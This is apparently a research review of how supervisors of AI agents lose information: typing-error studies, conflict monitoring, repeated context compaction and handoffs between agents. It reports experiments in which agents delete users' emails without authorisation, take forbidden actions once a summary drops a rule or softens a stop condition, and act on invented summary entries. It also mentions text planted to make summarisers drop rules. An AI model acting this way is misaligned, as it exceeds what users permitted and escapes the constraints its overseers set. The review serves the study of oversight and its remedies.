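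This looks like a supervisor relying on its summary when the sub-policy has better information, but the typists may just have been sensible. Suppose a typist gets one word in ten wrong and assumes that a computer garbles one word in 100,000. When a misspelling appears, a typing error is 10,000 times more likely to be the cause than a computer error, and a vague feeling of having typed the word correctly shouldn't change that conclusion.

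The third experiment helps to separate these readings because Logan and Crump told the typists that the computer might insert or correct errors. The typists now recognised the inserted errors fairly accurately, but they still tended to take credit for the computer's corrections. Their fingers again slowed only after real errors. Unless the inserted errors looked different from real ones, the typists must have had some information besides the screen, and trust in the computer explains part of the earlier result. The warning helped much less with the corrections, probably because a correctly spelled word gives a typist no reason for suspicion. A payments supervisor that knows its summaries may be wrong has the same difficulty with a summary that shows no problems.

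### Typing without a screen

Snyder, Logan and Yamaguchi (2015), in *Watch what you type*, found that typists reported their errors more accurately when they could see their typing, but slowed down just as much after errors when the screen or their hands were hidden. They also took longer to begin a word when the screen was blank. Snyder and colleagues suggest that the outer loop compensates for the missing view by having the inner loop prepare more cautiously.

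Typists can notice many of their errors even when the screen doesn't show what they typed. In *Using Signal Detection Theory to Investigate the Role of Visual Information* (Pinet and Nozari, 2020), people typed dictated words against a deadline and then reported whether they had made an error. They noticed 69% of their errors when the letters were visible and 54% when the screen was blank. This counts against a strict version of the two-loop theory in which the outer loop judges only by the screen.

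| What the typist saw | Errors noticed | Errors the typist tried to correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Letters | 69% | 19% |
| Dots | 57% | 9% |
| Nothing | 55% | 4% |

Without the screen, typists still noticed most of their errors but almost stopped correcting them. Worse evidence explains only part of this change. Pinet and Nozari measured d′, the distance in standard deviations between the signals that errors and correct words produce. In the first experiment, hiding the screen lowered d′ by about 0.8 for both noticing and correcting. But the typists also demanded stronger evidence before correcting a word, though not before reporting an error. Pinet and Nozari attribute this to the effort of stopping, deleting, retyping and resuming, which is wasted if the correction is unnecessary.

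The dots showed how many letters had appeared but not which ones. They still roughly doubled the correction rate, while barely changing how many errors the typists noticed. Pinet and Nozari (2021), in *The role of visual feedback in detecting and correcting typing errors*, again found that positions raised the correction rate independently of the chance of noticing an error. A supervisor may therefore know that something has gone wrong but not correct it because it can't tell where the error is. In the payments case, invoice numbers could make a warning usable even if they didn't make the fault easier to detect.

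### Repairs the typist doesn't notice

In Logan's version of the theory, the outer loop takes part in every repair, because a typist has to issue the word again before the inner loop can resume. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, challenged this with nearly 15,000 errors from two studies. In the first study, typists reported no error in 19% of the words where they had used the backspace key. The figure was 10% in the second study, which had stricter questions.

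Typists might have misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button, so in the second study they typed out yes or no. Those who had used the backspace but denied making an error were also asked directly whether they had tried to correct one, and they still answered no 61% of the time. Typists might also have forgotten their corrections. People usually remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, so forgotten corrections should cluster in the middle of words, but the unreported ones were, if anything, most common at the ends.

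Pinet and Nozari propose that a wrong letter and the right one are often active at the same time, so the system can replace the wrong letter while it also directs attention to the error. If the repair finishes before attention shifts, the typist never becomes aware of it. Consistent with this, unreported repairs were slightly faster than reported ones, but only at the backspace and the replacement letter. Unreported repairs are a minority, so the outer loop may still handle most corrections, but they are enough to refute the claim that every repair needs conscious control.

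Typists failed to report 23% of the repairs that produced the correct word, compared with 11% of those that didn't. The cause isn't certain. Seeing the correct word on the screen might erase the impression of an error, or easy repairs might be both faster and more successful. Either way, a supervisor relying on such reports would underestimate how often its sub-policy goes wrong, mainly missing faults that the sub-policy can fix for now. For example, a payments sub-policy that pays bills twice and reverses the second payment without reporting it may look sound until the bank stops allowing reversals.

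In the second study, typists also made the opposite error, reporting that they had attempted a correction on 825 trials in which they had never pressed the backspace key.

### The cost of watching the hands

Watching their hands may not help typists make up for what the screen leaves out, because attending to the hands disrupts skilled typing. In *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing* (2009), Logan and Crump showed skilled typists a word with a cue to type either all of it or only the letters that belong to one hand. Typing only one hand's letters requires knowing which hand is about to move, which the outer loop normally ignores. This made typing markedly slower and less accurate.

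The disruption might have come simply from the oddity of leaving letters out. In a second experiment, Logan and Crump marked the same letters by colour, so the typists still had to skip some but didn't need to think about hands, and their typing wasn't disrupted in the same way. In a third experiment, the disruption returned when the hand cue was used with words that had no letters to suppress. Logan and Crump concluded that the outer loop has to monitor the inner loop's output to catch unwanted keystrokes, and that it slows the inner loop to allow time for this.

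The third experiment doesn't fully separate looking from intervening, because a typist with a hand cue may still be ready to stop a finger, and the disruption could come from that readiness. *Are fluent letter dyads really fluent?* cites later work by Tapp and Logan that also found disruption when typists directed their attention to their hands. There is therefore fairly good evidence that closely supervising a practised skill reduces speed and accuracy. Such supervision may still be worthwhile, for example when typing a long password slowly avoids locking the account. But a person who supervises this closely all day loses the speed that makes the automatic skill useful.

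### Conflict monitoring

A supervisor that can't watch constantly needs a signal for when to look. Norman and Shallice didn't specify what alerts their supervisory attentional system. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) objected that, without such an account, a theory of control relies on a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in. They proposed that the brain monitors *conflict*, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses.

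The standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green. Reading is so automatic that the response "red" becomes active alongside "green". For two responses that inhibit each other, and leaving out a constant factor, Botvinick and colleagues measured conflict as

conflict = w × a₁ × a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the activation levels of the two responses and w is the strength of the inhibition between them. With w set to 1, activations of 0.6 and 0.5 give a conflict of 0.30, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.09. If one response is fully active and the other inactive, conflict is zero.

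They added this measure of conflict to three existing computer models of laboratory tasks without changing the models' settings. Conflict was highest in the conditions where brain scans had shown the most activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. They then made high conflict strengthen control on later trials. Like people, the models now became more focused after a difficult trial and slower but more accurate after an error.

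The signal in these models indicates that conflict has occurred, but not where or between which responses. It can therefore change the strength of control but not its target, which the task instructions have already fixed. Botvinick and colleagues presented this limited signal as an assumption and described two alternatives. A separate detector for each pair of responses could identify the conflict exactly, while one detector for each stage of processing could give its general location. They didn't have the data to determine which the brain uses.

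A vague alarm can still be useful. Botvinick and colleagues describe a neural network from the early 1990s that steered a vehicle using camera images. On an ordinary road, the network's output had a single smooth peak around one steering direction. At a fork, the two available paths competed and distorted the peak. A program that measured the distortion could then call for outside guidance without having to analyze the road or how the network worked.

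Such an alarm would miss a sub-policy that strongly favours a wrong action and has no active alternative, because the formula then gives no conflict. Botvinick and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to wait two seconds before responding. Their errors didn't produce the brain signal that normally follows a mistake, presumably because the competition between responses was over by then. The payments sub-policy splits bills out of habit, so it would produce no conflict either, unless the company had also trained it to request signatures and that response was still competing.

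Researchers still dispute whether people work this way. The theory's best-known behavioural evidence is that distraction has less effect after a difficult trial than after an easy one. Weissman and Carp (2013), in *Congruency sequence effects are driven by previous-trial congruency, not previous-trial response conflict*, used reaction time as an index of conflict in 49 people. They found that this reduction in distraction depended on whether the previous trial had contained mismatched information, not on how long the response had taken. This counts against the theory to the extent that slow responses reflect conflict, but responses can be slow for other reasons. Schmidt (2019) goes further and attributes the main findings to simpler biases in learning and memory. For example, if the word "red" usually appears in green ink, people can learn to answer "green" to it without monitoring anything.

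The brain evidence is no more settled. Roelofs, in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, points to mounting evidence that the anterior cingulate cortex does not monitor conflict. By contrast, Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, cites experiments by Jiménez and Méndez in which the effect was largest after a long run of easy trials, even though participants expected a hard one next. This is hard to explain if expectation drives the adjustment. Nozari also calls the region's role hotly debated. This dispute does not affect the vehicle, where the method worked because its designer knew what a normal output looked like.

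### Explanations after the fact

After an alarm goes off, a supervisor would naturally ask what caused it. People easily answer such questions about themselves, but Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that the answers often don't come from observing the cause.

In one study, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers choosing each one rose from left to right, at 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Asked for their reasons, the shoppers talked about qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly.

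Nisbett and Wilson argued that people consult a general theory of what makes someone prefer a pair of stockings, and report whichever cause fits it. When they described some of their experiments to outsiders and asked what had influenced the participants, the outsiders' guesses closely resembled the participants' own explanations. The outsiders had no access to the participants' minds, so the participants' explanations probably didn't depend on such access either. Those explanations may still be right when the general theory happens to fit the case.

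Smith and Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that the comparison was unfair. An experimenter finds a cause by comparing groups who saw different things, while each participant sees only one version. A participant can therefore be wrong about the cause and still have some access to the process. If the shoppers inspected the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair when they saw no difference, the order of inspection influenced them, and they may have been correct to deny that position as such did.

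Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly well what they are attending to while they think aloud during a task. They do worse when someone asks afterwards why they acted as they did, because the answer may never have been in short-term memory and they have to infer it. By this account, a typist can report which word comes next more reliably than why the left index finger slipped.

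A later experiment applied something close to the altered-screen trick to explanations. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explain the choice. On some trials they secretly handed over the other photograph. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Otherwise they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the wrong face had. The choices mattered little to them, and people might well notice more swaps when something is at stake. But the experiment improves on the stockings study because we can tell that an explanation was wrong without settling what caused the choice.

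### Limits specific to people

A typist uses the same attention to compose, check and watch the hands, and attention is slow compared with fingers that strike a key about every sixth of a second. These limits cause much of the disruption to typing in the 2009 experiments. A computer can log every action of a sub-policy without slowing it much. Delay returns only if the supervisor has to approve each action before it happens.

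Typists can't inspect their own motor memory to see how they type. Engineers, by contrast, can read the rules of a conventional program. They can also copy and probe the parameters of a neural network, though these are much harder to understand.

Software also lacks some of the protection that people have. Fingers provide their own feedback and slow down automatically after a real error. A payments script that enters the wrong amount continues without slowing unless a programmer has built in a check.

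Any supervisor that judges work only by one report will accept a change to that report, so the altered-screen result has little to do with biology. A sub-policy that has detected a fault helps only if that information reaches the supervisor. In Logan and Crump's experiments, the information was in the timing of the keystrokes, where the experimenters could read it but the typists couldn't. Software leaves similar traces, such as retries, pauses and reversed entries, and a designer can send them to the supervisor separately from the summary.

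Nisbett and Wilson's finding is harder to transfer to machines because it concerns how people happen to produce explanations. A program could keep an exact record of the rule behind each action and report that. Language models learned to explain behaviour largely from human text, which is some reason to suspect that they also give plausible causes instead of the real ones. Only experiments on the models can show whether they do.

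## What is lost when a record is compressed again and again?

Unlike a typist, who judges each word moments after typing it, the supervisor of a long-running agent often works from an account that a language model has shortened several times, each time from the previous short version.

### How a running summary is built

An agent that works for long enough has to compact its context many times. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, set out the steps. Each time, a language model called the compressor reads the previous summary together with everything that has happened since, and writes a new summary to replace both. Leaving out the task instructions and the latest exchange, which their setup keeps word for word, the rule is

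Mₜ = C(Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

where Mₜ is the summary after compaction number t, Hₜ is the history since the previous compaction, C is the compressor and M₀ is empty. The alternative is to write every summary from the full record:

Sₜ = C(H₁, H₂, …, Hₜ)

The two methods give the same result at the first compaction. By the third, the running summary is C(C(C(H₁), H₂), H₃), so the earliest history has gone through the compressor three times. If a fault left traces only in H₁, the data-processing inequality applies at every step:

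I(F;M₃) ≤ I(F;M₂) ≤ I(F;M₁) ≤ I(F;H₁)

A fact missing from the first summary can't return in a later one unless the later history repeats it.

A writer with the full record can also use later entries to judge which earlier ones matter. Suppose again that the payments sub-policy pays one part of each of the three split bills per week. The first week's summary is "3 invoices paid, all under the limit", because nothing yet suggests that the suppliers' names or the amounts are worth keeping. The writer of the second summary sees only that line and three more payments, and so on for a month. The writer of a running summary therefore never sees the four equal payments to the same supplier together. Someone who read the whole month's record at once would see them, and might then realise that the first week's payments mattered.

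Most deployed agents still use running summaries. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found this design in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several other coding agents, though Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. The agents usually store the full history but don't work from it, because of cost and delay. In one of the paper's examples, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes, far too slow to repeat for every user question.

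In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 unusual project rules, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the default three, into a simulated conversation of 88 turns. After one round of compaction, 91% of the rules survived, after two, 62%, and after three, 46%. But the text also became shorter with each round, from a ninth of its original length to a thirty-first, so the rules may have disappeared because the model summarised summaries or simply because there was less room for them.

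### Worlds with hidden rules

Yibo Liu's *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) separated these causes with 56 small text games, called worlds. The player, a language model, isn't told the rules. It reads a screen and types actions until it runs out of moves, triggers a rule that ends the game, or reaches the goal. Each attempt is called a *life* and is scored from 0 to 5 marks for progress. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate the settings that the dials need. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials are at those settings and the player has made one further move first. The player has to infer these rules from changes in the lamps and from the lives it loses.

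The rules of every world fit into a note of 300 characters. To check this, Liu gave such notes to the weakest model in the study, and it reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without a note. The starting situation changes from one life to the next, so only a statement of the rules helps, not a memorised list of moves.

The main comparison is between a single agent and a chain of eight agents. The single agent plays eight lives in one conversation and keeps everything it has seen. Each agent in the chain plays one life, starting with a note of at most 300 characters from its predecessor, and then writes the next note from the old note and its own life. The single agent and the chain face the same situations in the same order, and Liu averaged their scores over the last four lives.

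| Model | No information | Chain of notes | Single agent | Told the rules | Share of learning lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

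All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. The last column divides the chain's shortfall by what the single agent gained over a player with no information. By this measure, between 19% and 48% of what the models had learned from experience was lost in the notes. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives, and for the other two, after two and a half or three.

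### Separating repeated from single compression

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways: the player changes, the past has to fit into 300 characters, and each writer works from only the previous note and one life. Liu added two more chains so that each condition differs from the next in only one of these ways. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

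| Condition | What the player receives | What the note's writer can read | Mean marks |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Chain of notes | 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Notes from the record | 300-character note | The previous note and every life so far | 3.47 |
| Record passed on | Every earlier life in full | No note | 4.29 |
| Single agent | Its own whole history | No note | 4.24 |

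A new agent that reads the complete record does as well as the original agent, so changing agents does not itself lower the score. Summarising the record in 300 characters lowers it by 0.82 marks. Writing from the previous note instead of the record lowers it by another 1.82 marks, which is 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. For Terra, a single compression lowered the score about as much as writing from the previous note did, apparently because Terra also summarises a full record less well.

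These figures probably overstate somewhat how much writing from the record helps. The ten worlds were chosen for their large losses, so they include some where the chain was merely unlucky, and an unlucky chain leaves more to recover. Across all 56 worlds, writing from the record regained 0.39 of the 0.64 marks GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or about 61%, so repeated compression is still the largest cause of the loss.

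Instructions to the writer helped much less. On the ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with the plain request, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one, and 1.57 with a structured ledger of what the agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open. With 1,500 characters, asking the writer to mark what it had verified and record what it couldn't explain gave 3.49, slightly worse than the 3.83 for an ordinary note of that length.

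The same figures show that a longer note helped, by more than two marks in this case. Liu interprets the longer note as a partial substitute for the record, because it has room for raw observations as well as conclusions. A writer that already had the record gained nothing from the extra space.

Liu also had another model grade the notes against each world's list of facts. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of facts that the chain's notes stated correctly rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth, and stayed there. A correct fact survived into the next note 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If those two rates stay constant, gains and losses balance when

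0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11) ≈ 56%

of the facts are present, which is close to where the notes levelled off. Liu concludes that a chain is good at carrying a conclusion and poor at reaching one. That is fair for a single handoff, but a fact that survives each handoff with a chance of 89% has only a 44% chance of lasting through seven in a row.

On the hardest worlds, notes from the full record contained about twice as many correct facts, 47% against 24%. Liu attributes this to some rules taking several lives to work out. Until then, agents have only observations that no single agent can interpret. A writer who doesn't know that an observation matters leaves it out, so the next agent can't compare it with its own observations. The monthly payments to the three suppliers would disappear in the same way.

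### Why a stronger model loses on harder worlds

If this explanation is right, the loss should be larger on worlds that are harder for the model. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks on worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, since one agent could understand such a world and write down the answer. It lost 0.62 marks on worlds that took three or four lives, and 1.01 on worlds that took more lives or that the single agent never solved.

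A model that can't work out a world even with its whole history has little knowledge to pass on. In the worlds built around machines, where a player has to infer what an indicator means from several different settings, the four weaker models learned little under any condition, so they lost only 0.2 to 0.7 marks. GPT-6.1 Sol could learn these worlds given enough lives, and it lost 2.23 marks. The weaker models had their largest losses in worlds that the two strongest models found easy.

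A more capable model therefore moves the loss to harder problems instead of removing it. This is bad for oversight, because people will presumably give stronger agents work that those agents can barely do.

Liu's worlds are small and artificial, and Liu makes no claim about how large the loss would be in real work such as software engineering. The agents also had to discover the knowledge that was at risk of being lost. Three other studies from 2026 examine instructions that the agent received in plain words, which should be easier to preserve.

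### Instructions that disappear

Chen (2026, *Governance Decay*) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, the models received a request that would break the rule, and a program checked their final action. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so the violation rate after one compaction was more than half the rate without the rule.

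Violations stayed at 0% when the rule survived in the summary and rose to 38% when it didn't. These figures include episodes in which Chen planted text meant to make the summariser drop the rule. A further test with GLM-5.1 rules out the length of the conversation as the cause. The model never broke the rule in a long, uncompressed context. It broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that left it out, and never after Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

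Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. Chen concluded that the summariser causes the failure, not the agent, but these results show that both affect the violation rate.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for widely shared norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models mostly refuse to disclose such numbers even without being told. The $5,000 limit in the payments case is the more vulnerable kind of rule, because a model could not infer the figure from its training.

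Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. With summaries of up to 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke 7%; at 15 words, 23% survived and agents broke 28%. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, from 0% before any compaction to 78% after four rounds.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, started from a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted. After compaction, they sent it a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

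Every session included the message telling the agent to continue, which might have encouraged it even without compaction. But the agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries lost it (37%), which suggests that losing the instruction was an important part of the cause.

They then tested 15 such instructions in conversations of about 100,000 tokens or more, in three settings (chat, tool use and research). They call these instructions *side constraints* because they govern how the agent does a task without being the task. On average, 17% survived one compaction. For 126 constraints from real software issues, no method preserved more than 28.6%. Survival reached about 90% in conversations of 10,000 tokens in one of the three settings, and was usually higher when the user gave the instruction late. Marking an instruction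 as important helped, but it could still be lost.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that instructions survived much better in 44 real coding sessions. A model extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and another model call judged that 81% survived in the next summary. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Many of the conversations that Wang and colleagues used were stitched together from separate ones on similar topics, with the constraint at the very beginning, and most of their summarisers were smaller open models. The instructions in the coding sessions also included descriptions of the product, which summaries keep well.

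| Kind of instruction in the coding sessions | Share dropped |
|---|---:|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Compaction dropped process instructions and prohibitions roughly six times as often as it dropped specifications of what to build. A second judge, from a different company, found more losses overall but also found the fewest among these specifications.

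### Why good task results can conceal the loss

Salle and colleagues also ran agents on three demanding benchmarks and varied how soon compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Task scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with context windows of about a million tokens that compacted often enough to test. For an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the score on one benchmark fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with the earliest compaction.

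Summaries preserved the rules of the task less well. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program, and three rules forbid it to copy the program, wrap the original or use the internet. The first summary left out 0.92 of these rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt asked the summariser to keep constraints. Part of this increase may come from differences between the runs that lasted long enough to produce late summaries and those that didn't. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped the most rules per summary, an average of 2.73 compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also compacted most often at the earliest setting, so it probably accounts for many of the late summaries.

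The scores stayed flat because the agent's work was on disk. After a compaction, it could reopen its files and see what it had built and what remained. The rules were only in the original prompt, so the agent couldn't recover them from its files. A benchmark that counts passed tests depends on the information an agent can recover this way, and doesn't measure the loss of the rest.

An agent can also recover lost information by looking it up again, but success rates don't measure this extra work. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Shuyu Liu (2026) cut an agent's context to a fifth by dropping old turns in planning tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks, up from 80% before the cut, a difference well within chance. But its average number of lookups rose from 21.0 to 63.9. The same treatment produced no increase in a second environment, where the agent could directly observe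 what it needed.

Many dropped rules also go untested, because nothing later gives the agent a reason to break them. In the program-rebuilding benchmark, agents later broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where a summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. Salle and colleagues note that this difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction. Chen's figure of 38% is much higher because every episode in that study ended with a request to do what the rule forbade. If a summary dropped an agent's spending limit, a company could therefore run the agent for months and see no difference until a large enough purchase came up.

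The agent may not notice that anything is missing. When Zahn and Chana had a model compress 2,000 facts and then questioned it about them, it answered 40% correctly and said it didn't have the information for the rest. When compaction removed project rules, the model carried on with full confidence and broke them. Asking about a lost fact reveals that it is missing, but nobody asks about a rule they assume is still in force.

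### Claims that the record does not support

Compaction can also introduce errors, because a summary can add claims without adding evidence. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as facts. The compressor therefore has to reason about how the task should proceed, and the agent can't later tell that reasoning from what happened.

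A model checked 26,881 entries in summaries from one widely used compressor for sources in the environment's outputs or the previous summary. It found no source for 3.4% of the exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, but for 67.7% of the entries in the list of remaining tasks. These are upper estimates, because the model tended to miss real sources.

In one case a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including some the friend hadn't asked for. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a particular entry in the summary, and in 25 of those 29 the environment's outputs either didn't support the entry or contradicted it. Similarly, in one of the sessions that Wang and colleagues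 describe, the summary replaced the user's request for suggestions with a task to delete promotional and spam emails. Repeating the user's instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13.

Only about a fifth of the unsupported plans and decisions that the compressor added to a summary reappeared in the next one, so these additions mostly don't accumulate. The compressor wrote new ones each time, about four per summary, which means that correcting one summary does little for the next.

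### From an agent's memory to a supervisor's view

These studies all measure what an agent can no longer use after compaction. None measures how many faults a supervisor misses when given the summaries, so applying the results to a supervisor is an inference.

The inference is strongest for an orchestrator that compacts its own context, because that is the situation these studies describe. The orchestrator can lose both its instructions and what it had learned about its subagents. The inference is also fairly strong for a supervisor that reads a sub-policy's running summary, because whatever the compressor left out is missing for every reader.

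But the compressors in these experiments wrote for an agent continuing a task. A supervisor needs different information, and a compressor that wrote for an auditor might keep different things. A company can also store its rules with the supervisor, where the sub-policy's compaction can't affect them. However, an agent can often make up for a poor summary by reopening files or repeating a query, while a supervisor without access to the record can't. If the $5,000 limit disappears from the sub-policy's context, the supervisor may still know the limit but have no sign that the sub-policy has forgotten it.

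### Remedies and what they recover

The easiest remedy is to tell the compressor what to keep, but this isn't reliable. Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to preserve every continuing instruction from the user. The instructions then survived more often, but still less than 40% of the time in the chat conversations.

Instructions survive much better when they are kept separate from the text being compressed. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and maintain a list of constraints, which they attached to every summary. Between 90% and 95% of the constraints survived. In a test with two possible answers, the share of compliant choices rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Chen copied the rule word for word into the context after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%. The agents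 still carried out 99% of permitted actions. Both methods need a rule that somebody can state and quote.

Min and Chen addressed unsupported claims by using a model to check every entry and delete those without a source. This raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. Because the previous summary counts as a source, an invented claim that the check misses once will be treated as supported from then on. *CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids summarising old summaries by throwing them away. It keeps recent material unaltered for longer, but the agent loses older material completely. That suits an agent whose work is on disk, but it would be a poor choice for a supervisor looking for a pattern that takes a month to appear.

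Such a pattern calls for Liu's remedy, in which the writer of each summary reads the full record. Storing the record is not enough. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of memory compression, argues that an archive an agent can consult should do at least as well as a lossy summary of the same size, because the two differ only on questions whose evidence the summary dropped. This argument assumes that the agent consults the archive. When Salle and colleagues saved the whole context to a file and told the agent where it was, task scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark.

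Rereading the record costs less than the $13 example suggests, because a system needs to do it only when it compacts, not at every question, and already has to pay for writing a summary then. Length is the harder limit. Liu's eight lives fit into one context window, but the record of a month's payments may not, and the writer would then have to read it in parts or search it. A search for payments just under the limit, grouped by supplier, would find the split bills in seconds, but only if someone had already thought to look for them.

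## Do warnings and stop conditions survive the passage between layers?

Suppose the payments company adds a checker, a second agent that looks for split bills by comparing bills with invoices. The checker finds that an $18,000 bill has no manager's signature and writes that the payment must wait. Another agent then reads a shortened version of this finding and decides whether to pay.

The studies of compaction mostly checked whether a rule was still in the text afterwards, but a warning can stay in the text and no longer stop anyone. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to share a redacted document outside the company before a deadline. A reviewer points out that this needs a security review and that the approval is missing. The handoff still mentions the approval, but describes it as a formality that can follow later and shouldn't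 delay the sharing. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

### Availability and force

Sun and colleagues call the first property *semantic availability*, meaning that the next agent can still read the information. The second is *operational preservation*, meaning that the information still limits what the next agent may do. In the example, the handoff preserved only semantic availability.

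The reviewer's finding was a *stop condition*, an established finding that forbids an action until someone resolves a problem. Sun and colleagues describe a stop condition by four fields, which are easy to fill in for the payments case:

| Field | What it states | Payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The action is blocked | Do not release the money |
| Prerequisite | What is still unresolved | A signature on the $18,000 bill |
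| Owner | Who can resolve it | The manager |
| Fallback | What the agent may do meanwhile | Hold the payment and request the signature |

The reader of a summary such as "12 invoices entered, signatures to follow" learns that signatures are outstanding, but not that payment must wait for them.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) present a slightly earlier and broader version of the idea in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. They argue that a constraint has "operational force" only if the agent has it at the moment of acting, it is attached to the authority under which the agent acts, someone can check the action's effects against it, and someone can later reconstruct why the system allowed the action. In one of their examples, a ban on deleting files outside the authentication code turns into "clean up irrelevant files". The new wording is still about deleting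 files, but it invites what the original forbade. Li and colleagues follow a constraint through a whole task, including memory, tools and audit, while Sun and colleagues isolated one handoff, which makes it easier to tell where the constraint lost its force.

### Stop conditions in a single handoff

Sun and colleagues invented office tasks such as exporting customer data, sharing restricted documents and changing audit logs. Each task had a fixed set of permissions, one unresolved problem and a short list of possible actions. A model with full information first reviewed the task and identified the problem. A model then wrote a handoff. A separate model call, the *executor*, read the handoff, the goal and some notes, then chose an action without seeing the policy or the approval records.

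The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. In every episode, the reviewer had identified the problem correctly and the permissions never changed, so neither a missed problem nor a new approval could explain a forbidden action. The episodes varied in how the writer produced the handoff. Sun and colleagues counted a stop condition as *deactivated* if the handoff had turned it into a caveat, put it off, or left out something the executor needed.

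| How the writer treated the stop condition | Episodes | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passed it on directly | 336 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Left the approval for the executor to sort out | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Compressed it repeatedly | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
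| Compressed it in a format that kept its structure | 72 | 27.8% | 0.0% |

Repeated compression deactivated nearly every stop condition, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to the executor (*ownership deferral*). How badly a handoff is damaged therefore doesn't predict how often the executor takes forbidden actions. This may be because ownership deferral can make a note look like permission, whereas a heavily compressed note may only be vague, and an executor can respond to a vague note by choosing a safe action.

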